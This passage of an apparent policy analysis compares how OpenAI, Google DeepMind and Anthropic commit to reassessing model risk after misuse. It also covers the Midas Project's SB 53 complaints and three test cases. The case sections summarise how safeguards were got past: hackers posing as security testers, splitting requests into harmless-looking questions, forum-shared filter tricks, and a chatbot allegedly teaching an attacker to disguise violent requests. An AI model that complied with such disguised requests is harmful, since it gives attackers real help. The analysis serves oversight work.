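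Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more tentative. For models that have reached one of its capability thresholds, risk assessments and safeguards "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring", including information about incidents. After a model's first release, a new full test of dangerous capabilities depends on whether a later version is meaningfully more capable, not on how people have used the existing one. The company can consider how often people attempt misuse when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards, which could also justify weaker safeguards if attempts are rare.

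Google DeepMind's framework treats a model as an acceptable risk if it has reached none of the thresholds. The most informative misuse would therefore be a case showing that the model can do something the tests missed. The company writes that it will "strive to learn" from monitoring and incidents, but sets out no specific step for such a case.

Google DeepMind leaves these decisions to "the appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), was more specific and named three internal councils that could approve the company's response plans. Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, but does not make clear whether the forum would also review a release again after misuse. A critique titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance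 section "thin" and finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic said that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the law and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The announcement lists responding to safety incidents as one of the topics the compliance framework covers, but does not describe what would prompt a new risk assessment.

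Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the clearest timetable of the three. The company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Misuse does not trigger an extra analysis, but each Risk Report must discuss how well the safeguards work, so a serious failure should appear in the next one.

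Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report and any resulting plans. They also need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust if they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Because the policy is voluntary, a late Risk Report would not by itself violate SB 53.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic (voluntary policy) |
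|---|---|---|---|
| Does misuse trigger a new assessment? | It can after a serious incident, for models under the EU Act | It "may" lead to an update | No, but it should inform the next regular report |
| Who decides? | Not specified for individual models | "The appropriate governance function" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| How fast? | No set time, though OpenAI considers updates for its most capable models every six months | No set time | In the next report, due every three to six months |

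### The Midas Project's complaints

A dispute over OpenAI's framework shows how much depends on the exact wording. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The framework sets tiers for how dangerous a model is, and covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. After publishing it, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

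OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, rating Astra "critical" for cyber risk. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, and that the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". In May, OpenAI (2026) had similarly called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

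OpenAI writes in its framework that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of its tiers for loss of control as "exploratory". Fortune's article describes a firmer commitment, to give each new model a tier in every category. OpenAI's looser wording gives it a reasonable defence for not publishing tiers.

The defence is weaker on loss of control as a whole, because OpenAI also writes, without that qualification, that it currently estimates how likely and how severe this risk is. SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of any such assessment when it releases a model. OpenAI should be able to point to that summary unless it never made the estimate, in which case it seems to have broken its own framework.

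A complaint about misuse would be harder to bring than the Midas Project's, partly because OpenAI's promises to reassess contain phrases such as "as appropriate" and "from time to time", which leave even more room for argument. The Midas Project could also use public evidence, because anyone can check whether a model's documentation includes a tier. Outsiders usually can't see a near miss, so they can't tell that the company should have reassessed the risk. An employee would probably have to report the failure, or the Attorney General would have to investigate.

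### Applying the rules to three cases

#### The blocked weapons request

Anthropic's classifier blocked the request for help with altering a virus, which was evidence that the safeguard worked. A signatory must still take such a case into account in its monitoring, but a complete refusal does not undermine the reasons for releasing the model.

Evidence that the applicants had obtained the same help another way would change this. Anthropic might find in its logs that they had already got the crucial steps by splitting them into harmless-looking questions. Or a biologist might tell the company that help it had considered clerical had solved a difficult problem. Either finding would suggest that the safeguards worked less well than the company had assumed, and could require a new assessment even if nobody had made anything dangerous.

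A competitor's model also received the prompts that Claude refused. If it answered them, the competitor may have had a near miss of its own. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected companies, so the competitor could hardly claim not to know about the problem. The near miss might also count for Anthropic if the two models are similar, though the refusals are good evidence that Claude's safeguards are stronger.

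In the US, the blocked request creates no obligation under the statutes themselves. A large developer would have to reassess its model only if it had committed to do so in its own framework.

#### The espionage campaign

Discovering a campaign like GTG-1002 today would probably be enough to oblige a signatory to reassess its model. The hackers got past the safeguards by posing as security testers, broke into several organisations and had the model do most of the tactical work. Large-scale cyberattacks are one of the Code's four specified systemic risks. Even if a breach by itself does not count as a serious incident, the campaign could be a near miss or a material change in how people use the model.

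The company's best argument against reassessing would be that it had expected a campaign like this. If its Model Report assumed that hackers could automate most of an intrusion, and explained why the risk was still acceptable, the campaign might confirm the report's assumptions. Evidence that the model had worked more independently than in the company's tests, or that the safeguards had failed far more often, would defeat that argument.

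Under OpenAI's tiers for cyber risk, misuse can reveal that an earlier assessment was wrong. Tier 1 includes material help with attacks that use known methods. Tier 2 includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. If hackers used a model rated Tier 1 to automate such an operation, OpenAI would have strong evidence that the rating was too low. If the model was already in Tier 2, OpenAI would learn more about the safeguards than about the model's abilities.

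Under the state laws, the duty to reassess risk also depends on the developer's framework. After a critical safety incident, the developer must at least follow its published response procedures, but GTG-1002 probably was not such an incident.

#### A batch of routine bans

A company that closes tens of thousands of accounts a day, as Anthropic does, could not carry out a full assessment after each ban. A ban for a fake address or an unpaid bill provides no information about systemic risk. Even a ban for a frightening conversation usually shows only that one person had bad intentions and that the company noticed.

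A pattern among bans could require a company to reassess risk, for example if hundreds of users had copied the same trick from a forum to get past a filter, or if several unconnected users had received real help with the same pathogen. A company can find these patterns only if it records why it closed each account and what the user had obtained before then. The rise in Anthropic's bans in 2026 does not by itself require a reassessment, but it would matter if a growing share of those users had obtained dangerous help before the company stopped them.

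A single ban can also matter later. If a banned user kills someone with the model's help, the company has a serious incident, but one shooting may still reveal little about systemic risk. ChatGPT allegedly taught the Tumbler Ridge attacker how to disguise violent requests, which could matter more for a reassessment than the weapons advice she allegedly received. If the model would teach other users the same technique, and the technique also got past the filters for biology or hacking, OpenAI would have to ask whether those safeguards were as strong as it had assumed.
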